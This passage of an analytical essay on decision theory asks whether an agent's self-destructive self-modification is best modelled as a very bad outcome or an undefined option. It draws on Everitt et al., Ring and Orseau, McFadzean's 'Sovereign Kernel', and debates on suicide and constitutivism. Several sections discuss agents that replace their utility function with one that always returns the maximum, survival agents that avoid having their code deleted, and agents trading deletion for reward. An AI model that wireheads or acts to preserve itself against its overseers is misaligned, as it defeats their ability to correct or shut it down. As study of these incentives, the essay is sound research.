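# Self-Destructive Self-Modification in Decision Theory: Undefined Option or Very Bad Outcome?

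## How a choice to rewrite oneself is modelled

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it wants and believes. Most of the theory assumes that after the agent acts, the same agent is there to act again, but some choices break that assumption. A person can take a drug that changes what they care about, and a program with access to its own files can alter the code that makes its decisions. A self-modification is an act by which an agent changes its own code, preferences or way of deciding. Some self-modifications destroy the agent as a decision maker.

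A theorist can model a self-destructive modification as a very bad outcome, with a value far below the others, or give it no value at all, so that the agent never compares it with anything. Whether these approaches differ in substance or only in notation depends on the rest of the decision model.

### Options, outcomes and expected utility

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, starts with someone choosing between spending a year living on a boat and staying in her home town. The outcome also depends on whether the boat is seaworthy, which she can't control. Theorists call such a condition a state of the world. An option and a state together determine an outcome, and a utility is a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. Thoma assigns a utility of 200 to a year on a seaworthy boat, 20 to a year on a leaky one, and 100 to a year at home in either state. If the boat has an even chance of being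 seaworthy, the expected utility of living on it is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she should go.

An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Under the standard rule, the agent chooses an option with the highest expected utility. When the agent knows for certain what each option leads to, this means choosing an option whose outcome has the highest utility.

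Two details of this model matter a lot for self-destruction, and the first is how finely to describe outcomes. Thoma cites a test from the decision theorist James M. Joyce. If the agent would prefer an outcome with some circumstance to the same outcome without it, the description must include that circumstance. So "ten paperclips, and I am still here" and "ten paperclips, and I am gone" are different outcomes for an agent that cares about its own survival, but they can be the same outcome for an agent that cares only about paperclips.

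The standard theory also gives every outcome a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists a utility function that assigns real numbers to consequences as the first component of expected utility theory. Self-destruction can therefore be given a very low number within the theory, but anyone who wants to leave it without a value has to change the theory and explain how the changed version works.

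### Self-modification as one more act

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that traditional models treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. These models therefore have no way to represent an agent that rewrites itself. A real agent consists of parts that the agent itself, or something else, can alter.

Models of self-modification usually make the agent's next version part of its action. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau include the text of the agent's next program in each action. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) have the agent choose, at each step, both an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step, where a policy is a rule that turns the history so far into an action. An agent that picks its present policy again has not modified itself. The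 definition is broad enough to cover both a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, since both end up with a different future policy.

This is a simplification, as Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) acknowledge in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They too model self-modification through special actions, but they warn that it may not be possible to define what counts as a self-modifying action for an agent truly embedded in its environment.

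When an agent can rewrite itself, a modeller must specify whether it scores outcomes by its present utility function or its future one, because the two may differ. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that gets utility for legal moves and wins, and that discovers a bug letting it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. If the program scores the future by the function it will have then, the replacement is its best option. If it uses its present function and foresees how its successor will play, it declines, because the successor will have no reason to win at chess. In a third case, the program uses its present function but doesn't take into account that the new policy will choose its later actions. It is then indifferent to rewriting itself and may damage itself by accident.

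Unless stated otherwise, the agent judges a change to itself by its present utility function and foresees the change's effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent, if it also optimises perfectly, makes only modifications that are harmless by its original goals. They conclude that its utility function need not penalise self-modification, since the bad results of a bad rewrite already count against it.

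The proof depends heavily on perfect optimisation. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by a small amount ε. If it discounts the future, so that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, its worst-case loss by step t is ε/γ^(t−1), capped at the maximum possible loss, 1/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound reaches total loss at step 67. This happens because discounting gives a distant disaster so little weight that a rewrite leading to it can fall within the agent's present margin of error. This is only the worst case, and the same agent with perfect optimisation but slightly wrong beliefs does not deteriorate in this way. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the reassuring theorem, proved by Everitt and colleagues, as conditional and as holding for idealised agents.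 It leaves open how far safeguards persist when systems built on language models revise themselves repeatedly.

### Three kinds of self-destruction

"Destroy" has been doing duty for three different things, and an argument about one of them can fail for another.

The agent may make no further decisions because its program crashes or somebody deletes it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) formally defines this using probabilities that add up to less than one.

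The agent may also keep running without being able to deliberate. Ring and Orseau describe a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action and reinstalls itself at every step, and so can run forever. They call an agent "mortal" once it can change its code so that it no longer optimises its utility, so death in their sense does not require anything to switch off. The *Simpleton Gambit*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, describes an offer of a larger reward than the agent could get in any other way, on the condition that it can never again do anything except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts. If it has misjudged the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it. Deliberation can also be lost gradually, through a series of edits none of which looks fatal. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not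 a Behavioral One* (2026), an agent that edits how it learns can keep up its short-term performance while later corrections have less and less effect on it.

Finally, the modified agent may reason well but pursue goals that its present self rejects. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the stock example of Gandhi's pill to explain why goals tend to persist. Gandhi does not want to kill anyone, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to. He knows that he would kill people if he took it, and he refuses because his current values rank that outcome low. The pill need not impair his intellect. For the same reason, an agent that wants only paperclips keeps that goal.

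Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls an agent stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think the same way in that respect. The paperclip agent is stable in this sense. An agent that is content with any option above a fixed threshold may not be, since it can approve of becoming a maximiser if that option is above the threshold. So whether a change of goals counts as destruction depends on what the agent wants now, whereas a crash counts as destruction whatever the agent wants.

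Losing the ability to deliberate is harder to distinguish from changing goals than it seems. Everitt and colleagues observe that, in the ordinary model without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that is highest exactly when the latest action follows the policy. The simpleton therefore perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards repeating the same action. Its behaviour is compatible with either lost deliberation or changed goals, so anyone who claims that it has lost the ability to deliberate has to look at how the program produces its actions.

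### Keep, Upgrade and Wipe

The rest of the discussion uses a small example. An agent values units of some product and has three options. *Keep* leaves its code alone and yields 10 units for certain. *Upgrade* installs new code that yields 20 units with probability 0.999 and, with probability 0.001, crashes fatally before producing anything. *Wipe* deletes the agent, and in return someone else makes B units. Utility is the number of units. The crash and the deletion are both cases of stopping, but replacing the deletion with a simpleton program or a Gandhi pill would not change the arithmetic.

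With no special treatment of self-destruction, Keep is worth 10, Upgrade is worth 0.999 × 20 = 19.98, and Wipe is worth B. The agent chooses Upgrade if B is below 19.98 and Wipe, which deletes it, if B is above. This is the Simpleton Gambit with smaller numbers. Choosing Wipe when B is above 19.98 is consistent with expected utility theory, because it gives the agent the most expected units. A designer who wants the agent to refuse Wipe for every value of B has to add something.

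The penalty treatment still assigns a utility to every outcome, so the utility function remains total. An outcome in which the agent has destroyed itself gets its usual utility minus some large amount D.

The exclusion treatment uses a partial function, one that gives no output for some inputs. David McFadzean has proposed this explicitly in a series of self-published papers on what he calls Axionic Agency, which credit ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. They seem to have received no independent reply. McFadzean (2025), in *Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, defines an evaluation E(s, m), where s is the agent's present state and m is a proposed modification. E returns a real number only if the modification preserves the "Sovereign Kernel", his name for the minimum internal structure that evaluation requires. The agent chooses the best modification from the admissible set, which contains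 only those for which E has a value.

From this he proves that such an agent cannot choose a modification that destroys its kernel. The proof is correct and takes one line, because an option outside the set cannot be the best option in it. The result follows from the definition alone, and McFadzean says the difficulty is in specifying and enforcing the kernel. The proposal also may not cover all three kinds of self-destruction. It seems to cover stopping and the loss of deliberation, but he says the kernel is not a goal or a value, so a pill that changed only what Gandhi wants might leave it intact.

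| Option | No special treatment | Penalty treatment | Strict exclusion treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Upgrade | 19.98 | 19.98 − 0.001 × D | no value |
| Wipe | B | B − D | no value |

### Missing options and missing utilities

Upgrade has no value in the last column, even though it almost always goes well. The reason depends on whether the option or the outcome lacks a value.

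A designer can remove an option without changing the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preference as a relation between the options in some domain, and removing Wipe just makes the domain smaller. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can install only policies that appear on a list of names. If the list contains only its present policy, it is an ordinary agent that cannot modify itself. But such an agent may still assign a high utility to the world in which it has been wiped and B units exist, in which case it would prefer that somebody else wipe it.

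Leaving an outcome without a utility has wider effects, because it also affects every option that might lead to that outcome. The expected utility of Upgrade is a sum of two terms, one of which is now missing. Setting the missing term to zero gives 19.98, but that assigns the crash a utility of zero instead of leaving it undefined. Dropping the crash and scaling the remaining probability up to one gives 20, but the agent then treats the upgrade as perfectly safe. The remaining possibility is to treat any option with a missing term as undefined too, in which case the agent gives up an expected gain of almost 10 units because of a one-in-a-thousand risk.

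The strict rule in McFadzean's *Agency as Semantic Constraint* (2025) takes that last course, admitting a modification only if every state it may lead to preserves the kernel. His reason is that the value of kernel destruction is "undefined, not negative", because destruction removes the evaluator. He relaxes the rule to tolerate small risks, since every action carries some. Whether or not the argument about the evaluator succeeds, a simpler question is whether an agent that accepted it would ever act differently.

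### When the difference is only notation

Suppose the agent knows exactly what each option leads to, the menu is finite and includes at least one safe option, and both treatments agree on which options are destructive. Let g be the utility of the best safe option and h the utility, before any penalty, of the best destructive one.

An exclusion agent considers only the safe options and picks one worth g. A penalty agent considers every option, but no destructive option is worth more than h − D to it. If D is larger than h − g, every destructive option is worth less than g, so the penalty agent also picks a safe option. The penalty doesn't change the utilities of the safe options, so the two agents choose alike, even when safe options tie. If the only options are Keep and Wipe and B = 1,000, any penalty above 990 is large enough.

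The penalty agent still ranks the destructive options against each other, with Wipe for 1,000 units above Wipe for 5, while the exclusion agent does not rank them. As long as a safe option is available, this ranking never affects a choice, so an observer who recorded only choices could not tell the two agents apart.

The proof chooses a penalty large enough for a menu that is already given. If the designer instead fixes D in advance, the agent will accept deletion in exchange for more than D + 10 units. A ceiling on utility prevents this. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts by γ, so no future is worth more than 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 the ceiling is 100, and a single penalty just above 100 leads to the same choice as exclusion on every riskless menu that contains a safe option.

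The two treatments give different results when an option carries only a risk of destruction, as Upgrade does, and when every available option is destructive. They can also differ when someone else can threaten the agent with destruction, or when the agent is unsure which modifications are destructive.

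## Whether a change can be judged when no judge survives it

McFadzean argues that self-destructive changes should be excluded from an agent's options because an agent can't judge a change that removes its ability to judge. If he is right, even an infinite penalty for self-destruction is a mistake, because it still assigns the change a value. Otherwise, exclusion is one design among several, and a designer needs some other reason to choose it.

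### The Sovereign Kernel

McFadzean's evaluator is a partial function E : S × M ⇀ ℝ, where S is the set of states the agent can be in and M is the set of modifications it can consider. Modification m turns state s into m(s), and K(m(s)) is 1 if m(s) still contains the Sovereign Kernel and 0 if it does not. When K(m(s)) = 0, E(s, m) is undefined, so m is not in the admissible set, Adm(s).

A state has to meet three conditions to contain the kernel. Reflective control requires every irreversible self-modification to pass through the evaluator. Diachronic authorship requires the modified agent to continue the agent that did the evaluating, rather than replace it. Semantic fidelity requires the agent to keep its standards for telling coherent interpretations from incoherent ones, even if its entire picture of the world changes.

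McFadzean gives the name Reflective Stability Theorem to his one-line result that an agent choosing only from Adm(s) cannot author a modification that destroys its kernel. The result covers only modifications the agent itself authors. He distinguishes the states an agent can reach by its own deliberation from those it can reach physically, and holds that greater capability enlarges only the physical set. A cosmic ray or a hacker can still destroy the kernel, which he counts as a security failure. In intermediate cases, the agent edits no code but makes an attack likely, for example by leaving its system unsecured. *Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* (2025), a companion post to the formal paper, rules out actions that predictably weaken the kernel's security, so the restriction has to cover ordinary actions as well as edits to code.

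The follow-up paper adds that giving kernel destruction any value, even a penalty of minus infinity, is a category error, because it puts the end of the evaluator among the things the evaluator evaluates. McFadzean calls this "non-denotation, not prohibition". He means that the phrase "the value of destroying my kernel" refers to nothing, like "the largest whole number", and not that the agent disapproves of destroying its kernel.

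### What the argument needs

An earlier post, *The Reflective Stability Theorem* (2025), explains why this should be so. To consider a modification, an agent has to represent the future self that would result, link its own preferences to that self, compare the future with the modification to futures without it, and apply standards that it may itself revise. Each step uses part of the kernel. An agent that considered destroying its kernel would therefore be using the kernel to justify removing it, which the post calls a self-referential impossibility.

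The agent needs a working kernel for these steps while it is considering the change, not afterward. Only the step of linking preferences to a future self involves the agent after the change, and that step fails only if the agent requires a future self in every outcome it compares. Similarly, a meteorologist can forecast that a storm will destroy her weather station because her instruments work when she makes the forecast, even though they won't be able to measure the wind afterward. The post compares kernel destruction to a mathematical system deleting the axioms it needs to express the deletion, but logicians routinely use a strong theory to prove things about a weaker one that lacks some of its axioms.

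There are limits on how far an agent can reason about itself, but they don't support the argument much. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) consider agents that approve a self-modification only when they have a suitable proof about it. If the mechanism for reasoning about successors is too powerful, it leads to inconsistencies and the agent may accept obviously bad modifications, while if it is too weak, the agent can't accept obviously good ones. The difficulty is in reasoning about a successor that itself reasons. A deleted successor doesn't reason, so it is about the easiest kind to predict.

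It is also unclear which changes leave no judge behind, because the list of kernel parts varies between sources. *The Reflective Stability Theorem* post, dated a day before the formal paper, names diachronic selfhood, counterfactual authorship (representing alternative futures as one's own) and the ability to revise one's preferences. *Boundary Conditions for Self-Modification* (2025), from the same day, adds "universality of agency", which an agent violates if it comes to think that only its own agency matters. It also counts freezing one's preferences as kernel destruction. But an egoist can still compare options, and so can an agent whose values no longer change. Since these modifications leave a judge in place, the missing-judge argument can't exclude them, even if they are wrong for other reasons.

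The same post explicitly allows an agent to discard old goals and adopt new values. That seems to let Gandhi take his pill, unless wanting to kill already counts as denying others' agency.

### A theorem that is true by definition

Some readers objected that the theorem is a tautology. *Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* replies that the objection "is correct—and completely misses the point". The post says the proof is trivial on purpose and compares the theorem to the slogan that well-typed programs do not go wrong.

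A type system sorts a program's expressions into kinds, such as numbers and pieces of text, and rejects programs that misuse them, for example by dividing a name by seven. The comparison suits the kernel's intended role, which is to screen candidates before anyone asks how good they are. But proving that a real language's type system is sound takes work, because the checker applies its rules to a program's text, while "going wrong" describes what happens when the program runs, and the proof has to connect the two. The Reflective Stability Theorem needs no such connection, since "admissible" already means "preserves the kernel". Its proper counterpart would be a proof that a specific checking procedure approves only modifications that preserve the kernel. McFadzean requires the checker to have this property, and he lets it reject some harmless changes because no procedure can decide every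 case, but he doesn't supply such a checker.

Type systems also give little support to the claim about meaning, because a type checker restricts which programs are available without determining how good they are. Many checkers reject programs that would run without a fault, for instance when a type error is in a branch that never executes. A programmer can run the same instructions in a language without the checker, and may prefer the result to the one the checker allows.

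The post's defence of exclusion relies on ranking futures without a kernel. A cautious checker might reject every modification and leave the agent unable to change itself. The post accepts this and says that the alternative is worse. It also objects that ordinary decision theory gives every future a value, and so allows an agent to trade its integrity for a large enough reward. Both points may be good reasons to build an exclusion agent, but anyone who ranks stasis above the loss of the kernel has compared the two. *Alignment Is a Domain Constraint* could answer that the designer makes this comparison, and the designer survives. That answer doesn't cover the agent that trades its integrity away. This agent won't survive the trade but has still put a value on it, and the restriction would be unnecessary if agents couldn't do that.

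### Three ways to value a future self

Whether a future without a judge has a value depends on who is supposed to do the judging. In Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification, the designer must decide who that is. In one version of the model, an action can set the agent's next utility function instead of its next policy. The utility function at step k, written u_k, scores the history so far between 0 and 1.

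The three versions of the chess program are examples of what Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, realistic and ignorant agents. In each formula, t is the present step, h_k is the history up to and including step k, and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over every step k from t onward, and Exp is a probability-weighted average over the possible futures after the present action.

- Hedonistic agent: Exp_ig [ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k) ]
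- Ignorant agent: Exp_ig [ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]
- Realistic agent: Exp_re [ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have after that step, u_(k+1), whereas the ignorant and realistic agents score everything by their current function, u_t. The subscript on Exp shows how the agent predicts later actions. An agent marked "ig" assumes its present policy will keep choosing them even if it installs a different one, while an agent marked "re" correctly expects the installed policy to choose them.

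Suppose that γ is 0.9 for the chess program, so that the weights of all the steps add up to 10. The program earns 0.6 a move by its original utility function if it plays its best. If it replaces that function with one that always returns 1, it stops trying and earns 0.2 a move by the original function. If it deletes itself, it makes no more moves and earns 0. Either change takes effect after the present move. These figures are invented. Deletion is also an addition to the model, which represents damage as a worse future policy and has no state in which the agent lacks a policy.

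| Who judges | Play on | Install "always 1" | Delete itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | 6 | 10 | no value |
| Ignorant agent | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic agent | 6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each row. For the hedonistic agent, always installing the function that returns 1 is optimal, because every term in the sum is then 1 and the total reaches its maximum of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its successors will behave.

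The ignorant agent gives the same value to plans that differ only in which successor they install, so the three figures in its row are equal.

The reassuring theorem is the one about the realistic agent. It shows that such an agent, if it optimises perfectly, makes only harmless modifications in every situation it actually reaches. Suppose a possible successor would act badly after some observation. The agent's beliefs give every observation a probability above zero, so installing that successor would lower expected utility at least slightly, and an optimal agent would install a different one.

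The table has "no value" in only one cell, where the agent leaves the judging to a later self and no later self exists. McFadzean is right about that case, and a designer doesn't have to stipulate the result, because the formula calls for a utility function that nobody will have. But the same agent rates installing "always 1" above everything else. The principle that excludes deletion also lets a corrupted successor approve of its own corruption. McFadzean's condition of semantic fidelity is presumably meant to prevent this, but it checks the successor against the agent's present standards. If the agent can use those standards to decide which successors are acceptable, it is hard to see why it can't also use them to score a future with no successor.

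McFadzean's formula supports the same conclusion. The s in E(s, m) is the agent's present state, so the evaluator exists when it evaluates the change. Nothing in the mathematics prevents E from returning a number when K(m(s)) = 0; McFadzean chose to leave it undefined there. Anyone can extend a partial function to a total one by assigning values where it is undefined. The choice of values will affect what the agent does, but the function will be well defined.

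His claim is more plausible if the question is only which successor would be best. Suppose a club is electing its next treasurer. Dissolving the club isn't a candidate, so the members can't rank it against the people standing. Similarly, if E ranks possible continuations of the agent, deletion has no place in the ranking. But the members can still vote on whether to dissolve the club, and they can compare life with and without it when they do. An agent that can ask which successor would be best can also ask whether to have one. McFadzean keeps that question away from the evaluator by treating legitimate shutdown as a halt in the control system, which the agent never assesses as an outcome. That design is workable, but it doesn't show that such an assessment would be meaningless.

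### Agents that can lose their code

The theorem about realistic agents does not apply to Wipe, in which the agent deletes itself and somebody else makes B units in return. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself. Wipe breaks that assumption because the world responds directly to the deletion. The realistic formula still gives Wipe a value.

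Ring and Orseau do without the assumption and let the environment both read and rewrite the agent's program. In a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, they had allowed it only to read the program. With rewriting allowed, the value of action a after history h is

v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × [ w × u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′)) ].

The sum runs over possible observations o, ρ gives their probabilities, w is a weight for the time step, and h′ is the history extended by the action and the observation. The environment returns the program c, which determines the next action, c(h′), but the results are still scored with the original u. If c is unintelligent, the agent works out what c would do and the value of the results under u.

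Ring and Orseau also describe a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. Suppose an environment deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it on the next. The agent assigns the deleted step a utility of 0 in advance, even though no agent will exist during it. Once it considers such an environment likely enough, it never takes the action again. They argue for this last claim without fully proving it, but the definition of the utility is enough to show that even an agent that cares only about its own code can evaluate a step when that code is gone.

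Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also has the present function judge the agent's successors. He defines the value of a policy π after history h as

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′),

where a′ is the action π takes and π′ is the policy it installs. The same u scores every later step. He proves that an agent optimising this value keeps its own policy, provided that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write its program, and that it switches only for a strict improvement. If a switch were strictly better, it would have to be better after at least one possible observation. Cancelling the terms that the two sides share leaves a next choice that beats the optimal policy's own next choice, which is a contradiction.

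Everitt and colleagues note that this result shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself alone, and that the result also holds for ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. Theirs is clearly the more useful safety result, since a designer wants to know that things can't go wrong.

Hibbard's paper matters more here for its account of what a utility function applies to. In the other two models, the function scores a history of the agent's own actions and observations. After a deletion no observations arrive, so there is nothing new to score, and the 0 for missing moves in the table is an extra stipulation. The idea of an undefined value therefore has some force for agents that judge by their present function. If all that counts is what the agent will experience, the designer has to assign a value to its absence. Modellers do assign one. *Death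 and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, for example, finds that reward-based agents seek death if their rewards are negative numbers and avoid it if they are positive.

Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Here q is the model, and z is one possible history of the model's internal states, including states the agent has not observed. In one of his examples, he can't see or hear his dogs, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and rates them as reasonably happy. Another example is a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise.

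An agent with that goal could predict Smith's health for the ten years after its own deletion and score the result. Hibbard does not take this step, and he says his framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation. But this requires only a model that runs past the agent's last observation. Upgrade and Wipe can be scored the same way, because their utility is a number of units, and somebody can make units whether or not the agent exists to count them.

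### The same dispute about people

Philosophers have argued over much the same question about human death. In *The Ethics of Homicide* (1978), Philip Devine holds that to choose something rationally, a person must know what they are choosing, either from experience or from the testimony of people who have experienced it or something very like it. He argues that nobody can have such knowledge of death, so death is opaque and a person can't choose it rationally.

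Christopher Cowley's 2006 article "Suicide Is Neither Rational nor Irrational" makes a claim closer to the Axionic one. He argues that we judge an act rational or irrational by considering the future of the person who does it. Someone who dies by suicide has no future, so neither word applies. Cowley therefore does not class suicide as a bad choice, just as McFadzean does not class kernel destruction as a bad outcome.

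Cowley was writing against Richard Brandt, whose 1975 essay "The Morality and Rationality of Suicide" describes the person as choosing between possible courses of the world, one in which they die soon and others in which they die later. This description also supplies a reply to Devine. Every course open to anyone ends in death, so if the opacity of death ruled out rational comparison, it would rule it out for every choice. The courses differ in how long the person lives, what happens in that time and what happens to other people, and a person can know a good deal about all of these.

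Devine's requirement is also doubtful as it stands. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic doesn't need to know what unconsciousness is like, since it isn't like anything. The patient only needs to know what it replaces. If death is the end of experience, the same is true of death. If it isn't, Devine is right that we are ignorant of something important, but that is ordinary uncertainty about an outcome, which decision theory handles with probabilities.

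Wills are a problem for Cowley's point, at least if he means it to cover preferences in general. A will takes effect only when the person who wrote it can no longer judge anything. People still prefer to leave their savings to a daughter rather than a stranger. They take trouble over the choice, and they can make mistakes by their own standards, such as naming the wrong beneficiary. They judge the outcome while they are alive, using, in Everitt and colleagues' terms, a present utility function to score a future in which they no longer have one.

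A defender of exclusion can point out that someone writing a will compares only futures in which she is dead. Perhaps people can have preferences among futures in which they survive, and among futures in which they don't, but not between the two kinds. Yet people seem to compare the two kinds as well. A ship's officer who gives up the last place in a lifeboat prefers a future in which he drowns and a passenger lives to one in which the passenger drowns and he lives. One could insist that he has no preference here, or that he has made no choice, but that seems implausible.

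Cowley also thinks that pity and horror are the fitting responses to a suicide, and that judging whether it was rational misses what matters. He may well be right, but this is a point about how other people should respond to a death. It doesn't follow that the person had no preference between futures, let alone that a program couldn't have one.

### Conditions that an agent cannot reject

*The Reflective Stability Theorem* presents the kernel as a condition of agency and concludes that an agent can't coherently give it up. Christine Korsgaard gives a much more developed account of what agency requires in *Self-Constitution* (2009), where she argues that certain principles of practical reason are constitutive of action, meaning that they are part of what it is to act. She compares acting to building a house. Sheltering people is part of what a house is for, so a builder can't coherently accept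 that she is building a house and ask why it should keep the rain out. Similarly, someone who acts can't treat the principles of action as optional, and since human beings can't avoid acting, they can't avoid the principles.

In his 2006 article "Agency, Shmagency", David Enoch objects that a person could accept all this and not care. If agency has certain aims built into it, then a being without those aims isn't an agent. Enoch calls such a being a "shmagent". It does nearly everything that agents do but lacks the supposedly constitutive aims. He asks why anybody should mind being a shmagent. Similarly, checkmate is the built-in aim of chess, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to play chess.

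Luca Ferrero replied in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009) that someone can ask whether to play chess without playing it, but must already be an agent to ask whether to be one, since asking and deciding are things that agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to care about winning it.

That exchange gives little support to exclusion, whichever side is right. Ferrero's point, if correct, shows that an agent has to use its agency to decide whether to remain an agent, but not that it must decide to remain one. Similarly, a member of parliament can vote only while parliament sits, but she can vote to dissolve it. Korsgaard's argument also concerns what someone is committed to while acting. The argument in the Axionic posts requires the further claim that an agent can't act so as to stop being an agent.

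Enoch's question also matters in practice for machines. According to *Boundary Conditions for Self-Modification*, a system that destroys its kernel stops being a sovereign agent and becomes a "policy engine or optimization process". A policy engine can still run a factory or play chess. If an agent expects its units to be made faster once it becomes a policy engine, it has a reason to make the change, even if it knows it will no longer qualify as an agent. The designer may not want a policy engine in charge of the factory, which is a good reason to restrict the agent. But that reason depends on what the policy engine would do, so the designer has to evaluate the future in which it exists.

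### Self-defeat without contradiction

The Axionic posts call kernel-destroying changes "self-negating" and "incoherent", which could mean that such a change contradicts itself or only that it works against the agent's own aims. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, distinguishes the two. He uses Derek Parfit's definition, by which a theory of what to do is directly self-defeating if people who successfully follow it achieve the theory's own aims less well than they otherwise would have. Fullhart argues, against many philosophers, that this is not enough to reject a theory, because a self-defeating theory can still be internally consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism.

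In one of his examples, a 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent left-winger who knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent right-winger. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that commits $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to make the donation, regardless of what he does at the other age. If he acts on his present preferences each time, he spends the whole inheritance on two donations that cancel out, which at both ages he considers worse than giving nothing.

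The rule "satisfy your present preferences" therefore defeats itself here without contradicting itself. It gives the nobleman one clear instruction at 20 and another at 60, and he can follow both. The bad result comes from two judges with different goals, each using a consistent standard and each able to score his whole life.

Wipe isn't even self-defeating. An agent whose goal is units achieves that goal far better by deleting itself in exchange for 1,000 units than by choosing Keep, which yields 10. If it follows the rule of maximising expected utility, it will never follow that rule again, but the rule's aims are better served. The Simpleton Gambit can go badly if the agent has misjudged the offer, but then the cause is a false belief, whereas direct self-defeat, as Fullhart describes it, can arise even for ideal reasoners who know all the relevant facts.

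A designer may still want to forbid such trades, perhaps because they don't trust the agent's estimate of B or because they care about the agent's survival in a way that its utility function leaves out. Either concern would justify penalizing the trades as much as excluding them.

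## Options an agent is certain it will not take

An option can also lack a value because the agent is certain it won't choose that option. McFadzean traces the missing value to what destruction removes, but this certainty is enough on its own, so even a harmless option like Keep can lose its value.

The problem arises in evidential decision theory, which values an act by what the act would be evidence for. The agent supposes that it has taken act a and averages the utilities of the outcomes o, using probabilities conditional on a:

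V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), where P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it won't take a, both P(a) and P(o and a) are zero, and the ratio is 0/0. *Embedded Agency* points out that this certainty is hard to avoid in the standard theory. A probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own source code also knows what the code will do.

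The evidential value of Wipe is therefore undefined for an agent that is certain it will never wipe itself. This seems to yield the exclusion treatment without a further assumption only if the other cases are ignored.

| The agent is certain it will choose | Keep | Upgrade | Wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | no value | no value |
| Upgrade | no value | 19.98 | no value |
| Wipe | no value | no value | B |

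When an agent is certain which option it will take, only that option has a value. If it then picks the best option that has a value, it will do whatever it expected to do, even if that is deleting itself for no benefit. A missing value shows only that the agent is certain it won't take that option, not whether the option is dangerous.

### The five-and-ten problem

Agents that reason by proof have a related problem, but they end up with too many values for an option instead of none. In logic, "if I do a, utility is X" is true whenever "I do a" is false. An agent that can prove it won't do a can therefore prove the conditional for every X. If it can prove it won't wipe itself, for example, it can prove both that wiping itself yields 1,000 units of utility and that it yields none.

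The standard illustration is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The program in *Embedded Agency* has access to its own code and the code of its simple world, which pays out whichever bill the program takes. The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

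A long enough search succeeds, even though it seems obvious that it will fail. The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

1. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".
2. Suppose P is provable. The search finds the proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the $5.
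3. The first half of P is then true, because the program gets $5. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's own logic is strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The search finds the proof, and the program takes the $5.

Nothing in the proof is false. The program rejects the $10 because it proves that taking it "leads to" $0, which is true only because the program rejects the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, since the error appears only when the search is long enough.

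We can apply this to the running example by replacing the $10 bill with Keep, which is worth 10 units, and the $5 bill with Wipe, where B = 5. The same program then deletes itself because it finds a valid proof that keeping its code would yield nothing.

A program that tries short proofs first, and acts on the first one that establishes what both bills are worth, takes the $10, because the true values are easy to prove. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the program may well find a spurious proof first.

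### Valuing the act without its probability

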